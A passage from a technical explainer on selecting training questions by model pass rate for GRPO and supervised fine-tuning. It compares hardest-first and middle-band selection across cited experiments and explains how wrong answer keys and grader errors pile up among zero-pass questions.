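Here p is the starting model's pass rate, and p(1 − p) is the variance of a reward that is either 0 or 1. The variance is 0.25 at p = 0.5, about 0.05 at p = 0.05 or 0.95, and zero at p = 0 or 1. On this argument, the model has the most to learn from questions it gets right half the time.

The result concerns how much the model's answers would change, not how many more would be correct, although Bae and colleagues describe it as a lower bound on expected improvement.

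The proof also assumes that β is much larger than 1, so the penalty keeps the model very close to its starting point. The exact divergence is ln(1 − p + p·e^(1/β)) − p/β. At β = 1 and p = 0.5, this is 0.120 and the formula above gives 0.125, so the formula is a good approximation there but not a lower bound.

In practice, β is usually much smaller. Shao and colleagues set it to 0.04, and some later recipes drop the penalty altogether. At 0.04, the exact divergence is 11.8 for a question with a 50% pass rate and peaks at 20.8 for one with a 4% pass rate. The theory therefore does not show that a 50% pass rate is best under common settings. The paper's experiments, which did favour questions with middling pass rates, are better evidence.

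Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rollout Pass-Rate Control*, make a more modest case, based on four measures of how much information the rewards carry. With x successes in a group of N:

- **Entropy** is how unpredictable one result is, in bits: −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).
- **Survival** is the chance of a mixed group.
- **Advantage energy** is the average squared advantage, x(N − x)/(N − 1)². This version of the advantage compares each reward with the average of the others and does not divide by the standard deviation.
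- **Pair count** is the number of ways to pair a success with a failure, x(N − x).

All four peak at a pass rate of 50%. These are the values for groups of eight:

| Measure | 1/8 | 2/8 | 3/8 | 4/8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 0.54 | 0.81 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Survival | 0.66 | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Advantage energy | 0.14 | 0.24 | 0.31 | 0.33 |
| Pair count | 7 | 12 | 15 | 16 |

The values for 5/8, 6/8 and 7/8 match those for 3/8, 2/8 and 1/8. A developer has little reason to insist on a pass rate of exactly 50%, since a 3/8 question keeps at least 94% of the maximum on every measure.

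The agreement between the measures is weaker evidence than it looks because, for groups of eight, advantage energy is just the pair count divided by 49. The agreement also depends on not dividing the advantage by the standard deviation. The original GRPO formula does divide by it, which makes the average squared advantage 1 in every mixed group, whatever the pass rate. Zhu and colleagues say that 50% is a target for the reward signal, not a rule for the whole curriculum.

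One test of the idea changed the pass rates of questions already in training. If the model solved a question once or twice in eight attempts, it was given the opening of a successful attempt to continue from. If it solved the question six or seven times, it was given the opening of a failed one. Both changes moved the pass rate towards 50%.

A 4-billion-parameter model converged after 110 steps with this method and 211 without it. When Zhu and colleagues adjusted only the hard questions, it took 186 steps. Much of the benefit therefore depended on also adjusting the easy questions, which fits the symmetry of GRPO's scores. This model's best score on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, was about the same with and without the method, so its gain was in speed.

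### Dynamic sampling

Dynamic sampling applies the same reasoning during training by drawing questions until a batch is full of mixed groups. *DAPO* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used 16 answers per question and batches of 512 mixed groups. With groups of eight, dynamic sampling keeps questions with one to seven correct answers, as an offline filter would. But an offline filter that drops Question E before training drops it for good, whereas dynamic sampling can use it as soon as the model produces a correct answer.

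Without dynamic sampling, each update depends on fewer useful questions as the model improves, and so becomes noisier.

In the example pool, dynamic sampling would mainly replace easy questions with middling ones. Easy questions would make up 31% of the batch, down from 50% of the pool, while those with a pass rate of 0.5 would rise from 30% to 54%. Hard questions with a pass rate of 0.1 would stay at about 15%. With groups of eight rollouts per question, filling a batch of 512 questions would take about 929 questions and 7,430 rollouts.

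Yu and colleagues raised a 32-billion-parameter model's score on AIME 2024 from 42 to 50 by adding dynamic sampling. They added it last, after several other changes, so the experiment does not show how much it would have helped alone. Dynamic sampling needed more rollouts per step but fewer steps, and total training time changed little.

*Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) reports that dynamic sampling substantially increased the compute used in training, and that after about step 75 the model improved less with it than without it.

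*Reinforce-Ada* (2025) gives hard questions more attempts instead of using a fixed group size. When every question gets the same number of attempts, the hardest ones usually produce no successes and dynamic sampling discards them, which concentrates training on questions with middling pass rates. Extra attempts find more of the rare successes, but they cannot help with a question whose true pass rate is zero.

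### Supervised fine-tuning

GRPO can reinforce only answers that the model produces. SFT trains the model on a solution from elsewhere, so it does not need a successful attempt by the model. *On the Generalization of SFT* (2025) gives the standard loss as −log π(y*|x), where π(y*|x) is the probability the model gives to the supplied solution y* for question x. The loss grows as this probability falls.

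The same is true of each token. If the model gives the next token in the solution a probability of q, the push on that token's raw score is proportional to 1 − q. The push is 0.01 for a token with a probability of 0.99, and 0.99 for a token with a probability of 0.01. SFT therefore changes the model most where the model gives the supplied text the lowest probability.

*GFT* (2026) makes the contrast with GRPO clearer by rewriting SFT as reinforcement learning. In this version, the model earns a reward of 1 only when it writes the supplied solution exactly, and the algorithm multiplies that reward by 1/π(y*|x). If the model would write the solution once in a million attempts, the weight is a million. The weight cancels out the rarity, so the solution has its full effect however unlikely the model was to produce it. *Distill Where You Fail* (2026) similarly describes SFT as training in which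 every token of the supplied solution has an advantage of 1.

Zero-pass questions affect GRPO and SFT very differently. Suppose the answer key for Question E has its digits swapped, giving 187 instead of 178. In GRPO, the grader marks every answer of 178 wrong. As long as no attempt gives 187, all the advantages are zero and the mistake does no direct harm. SFT trains the model to write 187, and the update is large because the model assigns that answer a low probability.

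Of the 1,157 zero-pass questions in the example pool, 300 have wrong answer keys, so 26% of the training examples would teach a wrong answer if all 1,157 were used for SFT. The model can learn a great deal from SFT on the other 857, but even correct solutions are risky to train on if they depend on facts the model does not know.

Pass rate is only a rough guide to how much a model will learn from SFT, because it measures how often the model reaches the right answer rather than how likely it is to write the supplied solution. A model may always get Question B right by counting forward from 9:40, yet be quite unlikely to write a solution that converts both times to minutes. SFT on that solution would still change how the model writes. Pass rate is a better guide when the training text is only a short final answer and the model also answers without showing its reasoning.

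Some methods combine the two kinds of training. *Distill Where You Fail* uses guidance from a teacher model on questions where every attempt in a GRPO group has failed, because those attempts give the model no training signal.

### Rejection-sampled SFT

In rejection-sampled SFT, the developer has the model attempt each question several times, discards the wrong attempts, and trains the model on the correct ones. Zhu and colleagues point out that some people also use "rejection sampling" to mean discarding uniform groups in GRPO, which is a different procedure.

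Shao and colleagues compare these methods by the weight each gives to an answer. Ordinary SFT gives every supplied answer a weight of 1. Rejection-sampled SFT gives correct attempts a weight of 1 and wrong ones 0. GRPO's weights depend on the other attempts in the group and can be negative, so it also learns from wrong answers.

With eight attempts each, Question A supplies eight training examples, Question C three, Question D one, and Question E none. A question with a wrong answer key supplies no examples, and so does no harm, unless the model produces the same wrong answer. A question that is too hard also supplies none.

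Unless the developer adjusts the mix, most correct answers come from easy questions. Eight attempts at every question in the example pool would produce about 51,200 correct answers, with 74% from the easy questions and only 2% from the 1,500 hard questions, which have a pass rate of 0.1. Keeping at most one correct answer per question would raise the hard questions' share to about 10%.

The extra text from easy questions adds little. If the model always gets a question right, the developer keeps every attempt, so the training text is an ordinary sample of what the model already writes. On average, training on a fresh sample like this doesn't push the model in any particular direction.

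Fresh answers matter for harder questions too. Shao and colleagues compared answers collected once from the starting model with answers collected throughout training from the current model. The results were similar early on, but the fresh answers did clearly better later.

The three methods use each kind of question differently:

| Question | GRPO | SFT on supplied solutions | Rejection-sampled SFT |
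|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | No learning signal | Often a small push, but a larger one if the solution is written in an unfamiliar way | The most training text, but little that is new to the model |
| Sometimes right | The strongest signal near 50%, from both right and wrong answers | A push towards the supplied solution, stronger where the model finds it unlikely | Some correct answers to train on, and nothing from the wrong ones |
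| Never right | No learning signal | Often the strongest push, whether the supplied solution is right or wrong | No training text |

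## Choosing the cut and the order: hardest first or the middle band

The GRPO formulas favour questions that the model solves about half the time. But hard questions stay useful for longer, and the formulas do not show which effect matters more over a whole training run. Experiments have not settled this either. The hardest questions produced the largest gains in some, a middle band did in others, and several found little difference.

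### The case for the hardest questions

Pikus and colleagues provide the main evidence for hardest-first selection. They used the 7,473 training questions of GSM8K and the 250 questions of Tracking Shuffled Objects, a puzzle task in which seven objects change places several times and the model must work out where they end up. Half of the puzzles were for training and half for testing. Each model attempted every GSM8K question five times and every training puzzle ten times.

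From each pool they made four training sets, each with 10% of the questions: those with the highest pass rates, those with the lowest, those nearest the median, and a random sample. They trained a separate copy of the model on each set for 1,000 steps of GRPO, with one question and eight rollouts per step.

The table gives the gains in GSM8K accuracy, in percentage points. The figures in brackets are the share of training steps that had a mixed group.

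| Model | Easiest | Median | Random | Hardest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 3.5 (3.7%) | 26.7 (24.5%) | 29.5 (19.0%) | 34.2 (34.1%) |
| Qwen3-14B | 8.3 (7.8%) | 24.3 (18.9%) | 34.9 (18.4%) | 39.4 (29.5%) |
| Phi-4 | 14.9 (6.6%) | 28.5 (23.3%) | 36.2 (21.5%) | 37.3 (40.2%) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 36.5 (20.9%) | 39.4 (42.0%) | 39.4 (39.3%) | 40.3 (55.2%) |

Training on the hardest questions gave every model its largest gain. It also worked best on the puzzles, where it added between 13.6 and 32.8 points for the three models tested.

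Pikus and colleagues explain the result by the learnable percentage, the figure in brackets. It was highest for the hardest questions in nearly every case. Across the models and training sets, it accounts for about two thirds of the variation in gains.

A second experiment split 1,000 GSM8K questions into those with a pass rate below 25% and the rest. The low-pass-rate group had between 343 and 409 questions, depending on the model. Three models reached 84% to 92% accuracy when trained only on the low-pass-rate questions, 70% to 80% when trained on the rest, and 77% to 85% when trained on all 1,000.

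### Limits of that result

The gap between the hardest and easiest sets is large, but few developers would train on questions the model already solves. A random sample is a more realistic alternative. On GSM8K, it produced 86% to 98% of the gain from the hardest set. The hardest set beat the random sample by nearly five points for the two Qwen models and by about one point for Phi-4 and Llama. With 1,319 test questions, sampling error alone could produce a one-point gap.

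The lead over random selection was larger on the puzzles, at 4 to 15 points. But 10% of 125 puzzles is only 12, so the model trained on each of them about 83 times. Another choice of 12 might have given a different result.

The large gains also require low starting scores. Qwen3-14B gained 39.4 points, so it cannot have started above 60.6%, which is surprisingly low for a model of its size on grade-school problems. In the second experiment, Qwen3-8B had a pass rate below 25% on 371 of the 1,000 questions. Yet with extended reasoning switched off, the same model scored 83% on MATH-500, a set of much harder competition problems, according to *NebulaExp-8B* (2026), a report from the Chinese telecoms company ZTE.

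Weak mathematical ability is therefore unlikely to explain all of the GSM8K failures. The models may have given answers in a form the grader could not read, or run out of tokens. Pikus and colleagues also compressed the models' weights to four bits each, which can make a model less accurate. If format or length caused many of the failures, some of the "hardest" questions were ones where the model failed to present its answer properly, and training may have fixed that.

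The results for Llama fit this explanation. When it trained on the easiest questions, about 209 of its 1,000 steps had mixed groups, and its accuracy rose by 36.5 points. Training on the hardest questions gave about 552 such steps, but the gain was only 3.8 points larger. Most of the improvement therefore needed few useful steps and no hard questions, as one would expect if the model were mainly learning how to answer. The paper does not test this directly.

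The experiment also did not compare hardest-first selection with a middle band of questions that the models solved about half the time. Its "median" questions were only in the middle of the pool's ranking. At a 50% pass rate, a group of eight answers includes both right and wrong ones 99% of the time, but the median sets for the three Qwen and Phi models produced such a mix in only 19% to 25% of steps. The models must have solved most of these questions nearly every time, either from the start or soon afterwards.

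Pikus and colleagues also report that Qwen3-4B improved on AIME 2025-I, a 15-problem competition exam, only after training on the hardest questions. Given eight attempts at each problem, the model solved five problems at least once before training and six after training on the hardest set, a gain of only one problem. It solved four after training on the median set and five after training on each of the other two sets.

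The paper's abstract gives gains of up to 47%, and a blog post by Ye, one of its authors, gives a range of 34 to 47 percentage points. The largest gain in the paper's tables is 40.3, and two of the three gains on the puzzles are well below 34. Ye also suggests running the model once on each question and keeping the questions it fails, which takes less compute. In the example pool, this would keep about 3,600 questions, including 1,500 that the model solves half the time. This is reasonable for removing easy questions, but it does not isolate the hardest 10%.

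### The case for a middle band

Bae and colleagues tested middle bands directly. They first fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter model on 1,100 worked solutions, then trained it with GRPO on batches of 16 questions, with 16 rollouts per question. They filtered questions online, replacing any whose current pass rate fell outside the chosen limits. The model averaged 20.2% on five mathematics tests before GRPO, and the table shows its average afterwards.

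| Pass rates kept | Average score (%) |
|---|---|
| All | 26.3 |
| Above 0% and below 100% | 27.3 |
| 10–90% | 28.4 |
| 20–80% | 29.8 |
| 30–70% | 30.1 |
| 40–60% | 29.9 |
| Above 0% | 24.9 |
| Above 40% | 23.8 |
| Below 100% | 24.2 |
| Below 60% | 25.8 |

Every symmetrical band beat unfiltered training, and every one-sided filter did worse. A 7-billion-parameter model also improved, from 39.6% without a filter to 41.8% with the 30–70% band.

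Some of the differences are probably noise. Dropping only the questions with perfect scores lowered the average by about two points, even though those questions carry no signal about correctness. One of the five tests, AIME, has only 30 problems, so each problem is worth 3.3 points on that test and 0.7 points on the average. The 30–70% band still leads unfiltered training by 3.9 points when AIME is excluded.

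A narrower band also takes more compute, because the model must attempt more questions to fill a batch. In the example pool, filling a batch of 16 at the start of training would take about 57 questions with the 30–70% band and 98 with the 40–60% band. Bae and colleagues found that the 40–60% band needed fewer than half as many training steps to overtake unfiltered GRPO, but that its extra rollouts could make training take longer overall.

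Filtering offline removed most of the advantage. Choosing questions that the starting model solved 20–80% of the time gave an average of 26.3%, the same as no filter. Using a stronger 7-billion-parameter model's solve rates instead raised the average to 28.4%. Questions in the stronger model's middle band are harder for the starting model, so they may have become useful as it improved. If that is the reason, a developer who filters only once should choose questions somewhat harder than the starting model's middle band.

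Another experiment used offline filtering and reached a more favourable result. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) divided the training questions in MATH by how many of eight attempts were correct. It then trained three models on each group with GRPO. These are average scores on five mathematics tests:

| Training questions | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | DeepSeek-Math-7B-Instruct |
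|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 30.9 | 36.1 | 21.3 |
| All 8 attempts right | 33.6 | 43.0 | 20.8 |
| 1 to 7 right | 38.1 | 47.6 | 21.3 |
| None right | 31.9 | 35.4 | 19.7 |
| Full set | 37.6 | 46.7 | 20.8 |

Training on the questions with mixed results worked best for all three models. Training on these and the easy questions together also beat training on the full set, so removing only the zero-pass questions was enough to improve results.

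The improvement over the full set is only 0.5 to 1.0 points. For the 1.5-billion-parameter model, one extra AIME problem accounts for all of it. The paper also gives two averages for that model after training on the full set, 37.6 and 36.7, which differ by more than the supposed benefit of filtering. DeepSeek-Math did not improve with any of the sets.

The two Qwen models scored 6 and 12 points lower when trained only on zero-pass questions than when trained on the mixed group. Including zero-pass questions in the full set lowered scores by less than one point. These questions seem to dilute training more than they damage it, at least when the other questions provide a strong signal.

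The same experiment is evidence against setting the lower limit too high. Judging questions by only two or four attempts missed many that the model could solve occasionally. Judging by eight attempts brought these questions into the mixed group and raised the average scores of the two Qwen models by about three points over judging by four.

The researchers also looked for changes inside the 1.5-billion-parameter model using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into many separate features. They focused on features that are especially active on words associated with reasoning. Training on the mixed group strengthened the largest number of these features and weakened relatively few. Training on zero-pass questions weakened the most, while training on easy questions encouraged short answers and direct calculation. These results fit the test scores, but a feature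 that responds to words such as "therefore" may reflect how a model writes more than how well it reasons.

### A test in which the choice made little difference

*NebulaExp-8B* compares five ways of choosing and ordering questions for GRPO. Each training set had 10,000 questions covering mathematics, programming and instruction following, and the model trained on it four times. The score is an average over 11 tests.

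| Training questions | Average score |
|---|---|
| All pass rates | 59.89 |
| Above 0% and below 100% | 60.24 |
| 50% or more, but below 100% | 59.44 |
| Above 0% but below 50% | 60.74 |
| The easier set first, then the harder one | 60.41 |

The harder set scored highest, but only 1.3 points separate the best result from the worst, and none of the five runs improved on the starting model's average of 60.99. The final recipe raised the score to 61.85, using 53,000 questions with pass rates above 0% and below 100%. The larger training set may have mattered more than the exact cut.

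Nearly half of the harder set's lead over the easier set comes from one programming test, on which training on the harder set gave a score of 25.5, against 19.2 for the easier set. The easier set gave better results on MATH-500 and instruction following. The programming result is hard to interpret because the team attempted each programming question only twice. Each question's pass rate therefore had to be 0%, 50% or 100%, and none of these falls within the harder set's range of above 0% and below 50%. Unless the team used a different rule for programming, the harder set contained no programming questions.

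### Why the results disagree

The experiments use the same words for very different questions.

| Source | "Hard" | "Medium" |
|---|---|---|
| Pikus and colleagues | The lowest 10% of the pool, including zero-pass questions | Near the pool's median |
| *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* | 0 of 8 right | 1 to 7 of 8 right |
| *NebulaExp-8B* | 1 or 2 of 5 right, where there were five attempts | No separate group in this test |

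*NebulaExp-8B* counts a question with two correct answers out of five as hard, but that 40% pass rate falls inside the usual 20–80% middle band. The experiment's result therefore supports selecting questions from the lower half of the band, not the questions the model never answers correctly, which hardest-first selection ranks at the top.

The starting model's ability also changes what a percentage cut selects. In the example pool, the 1,157 zero-pass questions would fill the hardest 10%. If the developer removed the 2,000 questions that the model rarely or never solves, the hardest 1,000 remaining questions would all have a true pass rate of 50%. Hardest-first and middle-band selection would then choose many of the same questions. A pass-rate limit is easier to transfer between pools than a rule like "the hardest 10%".

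The length of training matters because pass rates rise. Suppose the developer selects 1,000 questions from the example pool after eight attempts at each, breaking ties at random. Suppose also that training eventually raises pass rates of 95%, 50% and 10% to 99%, 90% and 40%, whichever set the developer chooses. The last two columns show how many of the 1,000 questions would then give a mixed group of eight.

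| Selection | Never solved | 10% pass rate | 50% pass rate | 95% pass rate | Mixed at start | Mixed later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardest, including zero-pass | 432 | 558 | 10 | 0 | 328 | 554 |
| Hardest with at least one success | 0 | 708 | 292 | 0 | 693 | 862 |
| 2 to 6 right | 0 | 84 | 831 | 85 | 901 | 562 |
| 1 to 7 right | 0 | 155 | 540 | 305 | 727 | 483 |
| Random | 50 | 150 | 300 | 500 | 551 | 357 |

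The middle band supplies the most mixed groups at the start, but hard questions with at least one success supply more later, so the middle band would suit a short run and the harder questions a long one. In practice, the choice of questions also affects how fast the model improves, so the hard questions could overtake the middle band earlier or later, or not at all.

Requiring at least one success raises the number of useful groups at the start from 328 to 693. It also removes about 259 questions with wrong answer keys. The rule excludes some learnable questions, but the 1,000 places go to others that are more likely to help.

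The choice of test affects the results too. A plain average over five tests gives a 30-problem competition the same weight as the 500 questions of MATH-500. In *NebulaExp-8B*'s experiment, training on the harder set gave better results on AIME 2024 and 2025, while training on the easier set gave better results on MATH-500. A developer who mainly cares about competition problems could reasonably choose a different cut from one who wants reliable answers to ordinary questions.

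For a developer who filters once before GRPO, these results support dropping questions with no successes and questions the model nearly always solves, then preferring the harder ones among the rest. One such rule keeps questions with one to four correct answers out of eight. In the example pool, it would leave about 2,750 questions, about 1,900 with a true pass rate of 50% and 850 with a rate of 10%. The experiments did not compare this exact rule with the alternatives. A developer who filters online can use a symmetrical band, such as 20–80%, because the selected questions change as the model improves.

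### Hard questions in supervised fine-tuning

The cut can be different for SFT, because a model can learn from a supplied solution to a question it never answers correctly. *NebulaExp-8B* tested this with a pool of 150,000 mathematics questions and worked solutions. It trained Qwen3-8B-base for three passes on the hardest, middle or easiest 75,000. The average score over six tests was 43.1 with the hardest set, 40.4 with the middle set and 39.6 with the easiest.

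Training on the hardest set gave the best score on both AIME exams. On AIME 2024 it reached 48.3%, compared with 36.3% for the easiest set. On MATH-500, the easiest set did slightly better, with 90.0% against 89.2% for the hardest.

The hardest set may have done well partly because it contained more long solutions. When the team ignored difficulty and chose the 75,000 examples with the longest reasoning, the average rose to 46.6, which was also better than the 44.6 from training on all 150,000 examples. Hard questions tend to have longer solutions, and the team's general system for grading difficulty used question and answer length as well as pass rates.

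A developer could separate the effect of difficulty from that of solution length by comparing hard and easy questions with solutions of similar length. Without that comparison, it is unclear whether measuring pass rates is worth the compute for SFT, since sorting existing solutions by length needs no rollouts.

### The order of training

Hardest-first selection determines which questions enter the training set, not the order in which the model sees them. Pikus and colleagues compared different training sets, so their results are not evidence for starting with the hardest questions and finishing with the easiest.

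In theory, GRPO should do better with easier questions first. Take 1,000 questions that the model solves half the time and 1,000 that it solves 10% of the time. Suppose that training on the first half of the questions raises those pass rates to 90% and 40%, whatever the order. Putting the easier questions first would then produce about 1,975 mixed groups of eight from the 2,000 questions. Random order would produce about 1,557, and putting the harder questions first would produce only about 1,139.

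That calculation assumes that the order does not affect how quickly the model improves, and the measured benefits are much smaller. In *NebulaExp-8B*'s GRPO experiment, training on easier questions before harder ones gave an average of 60.41, compared with 60.24 for the mixed set (pass rates above 0% and below 100%) and 60.74 for the harder questions alone. The team suggests that a small model may benefit more from concentrated practice on hard questions, but the differences are too small to show that.

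The results on separate tests are also inconclusive. Training on easier questions first gave the highest score on AIME 2024, 46.7%, compared with 42.5% for training on the harder questions alone. But on AIME 2025 it scored lower than the harder questions alone, 28.3% compared with 33.8%.

Bae and colleagues compared an offline filter with a version that also ordered the batches by difficulty. Ordering lowered the average from 28.4% to 27.8% with the stronger probe, and raised it from 26.3% to 26.7% with the starting model as the probe. Online filtering with the same 20–80% limits averaged 29.8%, higher than all four offline results.

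For SFT, *NebulaExp-8B* ordered examples by length. Leaving out the short examples raised the average score more than training on them first. Mixing all 150,000 examples gave an average of 44.6, training on the 75,000 shortest and then the 75,000 longest gave 45.0, and training on the longest alone gave 46.6. The short-to-long order had the best AIME scores of the three, but it was worse than the longest examples alone at programming and instruction following.

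None of these experiments tested a hard-to-easy order. Random order is therefore a sensible default for a fixed training set. A developer with spare computing time would probably gain more from updating the selection than from designing a schedule.

### What to do with zero-pass questions

The simplest option is to drop them. The developer loses some questions the model could learn from, but the loss may not matter if the remaining pool is large.

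Another option is to set the zero-pass questions aside and retest them later. In the example pool, 646 of the 1,157 zero-pass questions have a true pass rate of 10%. If training raises that rate to 40%, the model would pass about 635 of the 646 at least once in eight new attempts. Retesting all 1,157 would take 9,256 rollouts, far fewer than measuring the whole pool again. The questions still without a success would be mostly the 500 that the model cannot pass, so the list would be easier for a person to check.

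A developer can also reverse a question. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* tests a method that hides one number in the question, supplies the original answer, and asks the model to find the hidden number. Question E could become: "How many strings of z digits, each 0 or 1, never have the same digit three times in a row? If the answer is 178, what is z?" The model can count the strings for each length in turn, getting 2, 4, 6, 10, 16 and so on, until it reaches 178 at length 10.

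For each number in the question, the method writes two versions that differ in where they place the original answer, so one question can produce several new ones. The 1.5-billion-parameter model averaged 36.9 over the five mathematics tests after training on reversed questions, compared with 31.9 after training on the original zero-pass questions and 36.7 after training on the full, unmodified set. Reversing therefore made the failed questions about as useful as the full set.

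Some reversed questions are easy to guess. If the hidden number in Question E is the "three", the model may try a few small whole numbers and find the right one without counting any strings. A developer should therefore measure pass rates again on the new versions and check a sample of the successful attempts.

The same paper tests a way to learn from the original questions even when all eight rollouts fail and GRPO would have no signal. The method uses the sparse autoencoder to give higher rewards to attempts with more activity in the reasoning features, and it adjusts how strongly training changes different parts of an answer. The combined method reached an average of 38.4. One risk is that it can reward a wrong attempt that resembles good reasoning.

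Guidance from a teacher model, or SFT on a worked solution, can help a model learn from questions it truly can't solve on its own. Both take more resources per question than testing again, which is a reason to retest first and use them only on questions the model still fails.

None of these options corrects a wrong answer key, and reversing the question can make a wrong key more harmful. If the key to Question E has its digits swapped, the original question probably does no direct harm in GRPO, but the reversed version would ask which length gives 187 strings. No length does, but the grader would still reward "ten", which the model might well guess. The developer should check the answer before creating new questions from it.

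## Why wrong answer keys and bad graders collect among the hardest questions

If a question has a wrong answer key, the grader marks every correct answer wrong. A model that solves the question every time then gets the same score as one that cannot solve it, so the question ranks at or near the top by failure rate and gets selected along with the questions that are actually hard.

In the example pool, 300 of the 10,000 questions (3%) have wrong answer keys. Dropping the questions that the model gets right all eight times removes 3,329 questions but none of these 300, so their share rises to 4.5%. Among the 1,157 questions that the model gets wrong all eight times, their share is 26%.

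The jump is large because the model rarely fails a question eight times in a row when the key is correct. It does so on 857 of the 9,700 questions with correct keys (8.8%), but on all 300 with wrong keys. Eight failures therefore multiply the odds of a wrong key by about 11 (1/0.088), from 300:9,700 to 300:857.

More careful measurement makes the concentration worse.

| Attempts per question | Zero-pass questions | Share with wrong keys |
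|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1,672 | 18% |
| 8 | 1,157 | 26% |
| 16 | 778 | 39% |
| 32 | 552 | 54% |
| 64 | 502 | 60% |

With extra attempts, the model solves more of the questions that have correct keys, so the zero-pass group shrinks, but the 300 questions with wrong keys stay in it. Their share levels off at 60% only because another 200 questions are too hard for the model. A stronger probe that solved half of those 200 would raise the share to 75%.

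A developer who trains on the zero-pass questions therefore gets a worse training set from 64 attempts per question than from eight. But the extra attempts make checking faster, because an expert can find all 300 wrong keys by reading 502 questions instead of 1,157.

Real datasets contain the same kind of false failure. Earlier researchers had labelled some answers from the mathematics model Qwen2.5-Math-7B as incorrect. Zhu and Kang (2026) rechecked these answers in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* and found that about 16% were correct. Some keys listed only one of several valid answers, and in other cases the grader had rejected an expression equal to the one in the key.

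In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) ranked 1,209 mathematics questions by how much the model's success rate on each varied during training. The model almost never matched the answer key on the questions ranked 1,207th and 1,208th, so their pass rates looked the same, but one question was too difficult and the other had a wrong key.

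### Other faults that look like difficulty

The answer key for Question D, the round-table problem, treats two seatings as the same if one is a rotation of the other. Counting rotations separately is a reasonable reading of the question, but a model that does so gets 28,800, and the grader marks it wrong. The model's single success in eight attempts may reflect how often it happens to use the key's convention rather than how well it can count.

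Other questions refer to a diagram that is missing from the dataset, so the model can only guess. Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, describe others that need extreme numerical precision or outside tools. Chakma and colleagues found that a tight token limit has a similar effect.

Such faults can affect most of a dataset. In *Human-Level Text-to-SQL via Reinforcement Learning on Verified Data, Without Pipeline Engineering*, Zhu, Choi and colleagues (2026) had experts check about 2,500 examples from BIRD, a dataset for turning ordinary-language questions into database queries. The experts corrected 61% of the examples. They found errors in 52% of the reference queries, 26% of the questions and 18% of the accompanying background notes.

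Graders make mistakes even when the question and key are sound. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of these errors. Programs that compare a final answer with a key mostly err by rejecting correct answers. On average they accept 86–93% of correct answers in mathematics, but only 35–58% in general science. In one audit of 226,000 rejected answers, 38.5% were correct.

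Language models used as graders mostly err by accepting wrong answers. On MATH-500, one such model accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of correct ones. A rule-based program on the same test accepted no wrong answers but rejected 10.4% of correct ones.

Wrongly rejected answers make a question look hard only when the rejections cluster on that question. Suppose a model solves a question 95% of the time. If the grader rejects 10.4% of correct answers at random, the measured pass rate falls to 85%, and the chance of eight failures in a row is still below one in a million. But if the correct answer is an interval and the grader cannot parse interval notation, it marks the model wrong every time.

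One study in the review found a correlation of 0.53 between grader failures on the same question across eight rollouts, although question difficulty may explain some of that. If the grader always rejected correct answers to 100 of the pool's 5,000 easy questions, all 100 would join the zero-pass group and raise its share of faulty questions from 26% to 32%.

Some graders also make more mistakes on harder questions. A model that graded without a reference answer rejected 49.0% of correct answers on the hardest quarter of questions and 0.6% on the easiest quarter.

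A lenient grader instead makes hard questions look easier. If it accepts 33.6% of wrong answers at random, a question the model never solves will have a measured pass rate of about 34%, which is inside the usual middle band. The question also has a 96% chance of at least one apparent success in eight attempts, so requiring one success would rarely remove it.

### Wrong keys that the model sometimes matches

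The example pool assumes that the model never gives the wrong answer in the key. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?*, call such a key inactive. They call a key active if the model sometimes gives its wrong answer.

In GRPO, an inactive key teaches the model nothing but still wastes computing time. The hardest 1,000 questions in the example pool include about 259 such keys, which would use 2,072 rollouts per pass through the set. An active key does more harm because GRPO rewards the attempts that match it and penalises the correct ones. SFT trains the model on both kinds of wrong key.

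Wang and colleagues give an example of an active key. A question about the wind pressure on a sail has the answer ∛2048, or about 12.7, but the key lists 12.8. In 128 attempts, the base model answered 12.7 (or 12.70) 57.8% of the time and 12.8 only 6.3% of the time. A filter would use the 6.3% as the pass rate and treat this as one of the hardest questions, although the model solves it more than half the time.

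With a pass rate of 6.3%, the sail question has a 41% chance that at least one of eight attempts matches the answer key. If exactly one attempt in a GRPO group of eight gives 12.8, training strongly reinforces that attempt and makes the other seven less likely, although about four of those seven will have the right answer.

A formula that Gupta and Joshi use for grader errors describes both kinds of key. Let ρ⁺ be the share of wrong answers that the grader accepts, and ρ⁻ the share of correct answers that it rejects. If the errors are random, they multiply the average training signal by

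J = 1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻

This is exact when advantages are not divided by the standard deviation. In the MATH-500 figures above, J is 0.90 for the rule-based program and 0.50 for the language model, so learning with the language model as grader would be about half as fast as with a perfect grader.

On a question with a wrong key, the grader rejects every correct answer, so ρ⁻ is 1 and J equals −ρ⁺. J is zero for an inactive key and negative for an active one, so training on a question with an active key pushes the model away from the correct answer.

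#### What selection does to active keys

Requiring at least one success removes inactive keys but keeps some active ones. Suppose the model matches each of the pool's 300 wrong keys 6.3% of the time, as on the sail question. The table compares three ways of choosing questions after the model has attempted each one eight times. The last column gives the share of mixed groups in which GRPO would reward a wrong answer at the start of training.

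| Selection | Wrong keys per 1,000 questions | Mixed groups that reward a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 30 | 2% |
| Hardest 1,000 | 172 | 16% |
| 1 to 4 right out of 8 | 42 | 2% |

Hardest-first selection makes the harmful share about seven times as large as in a random sample, because it picks nearly six times as many wrong keys and the sound questions it selects give mixed groups less often (44% of the time, compared with 57%). The one-to-four rule keeps some active wrong keys, but it also keeps many questions with a 50% pass rate, which supply far more correct signal.

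#### Experiments with both kinds of key

Wang and colleagues tested different keys by training a 1.5-billion-parameter model on the sail question alone. The model scored 36.0% on MATH-500 before training.

| Key | Can the model learn to match it? | MATH-500 after training |
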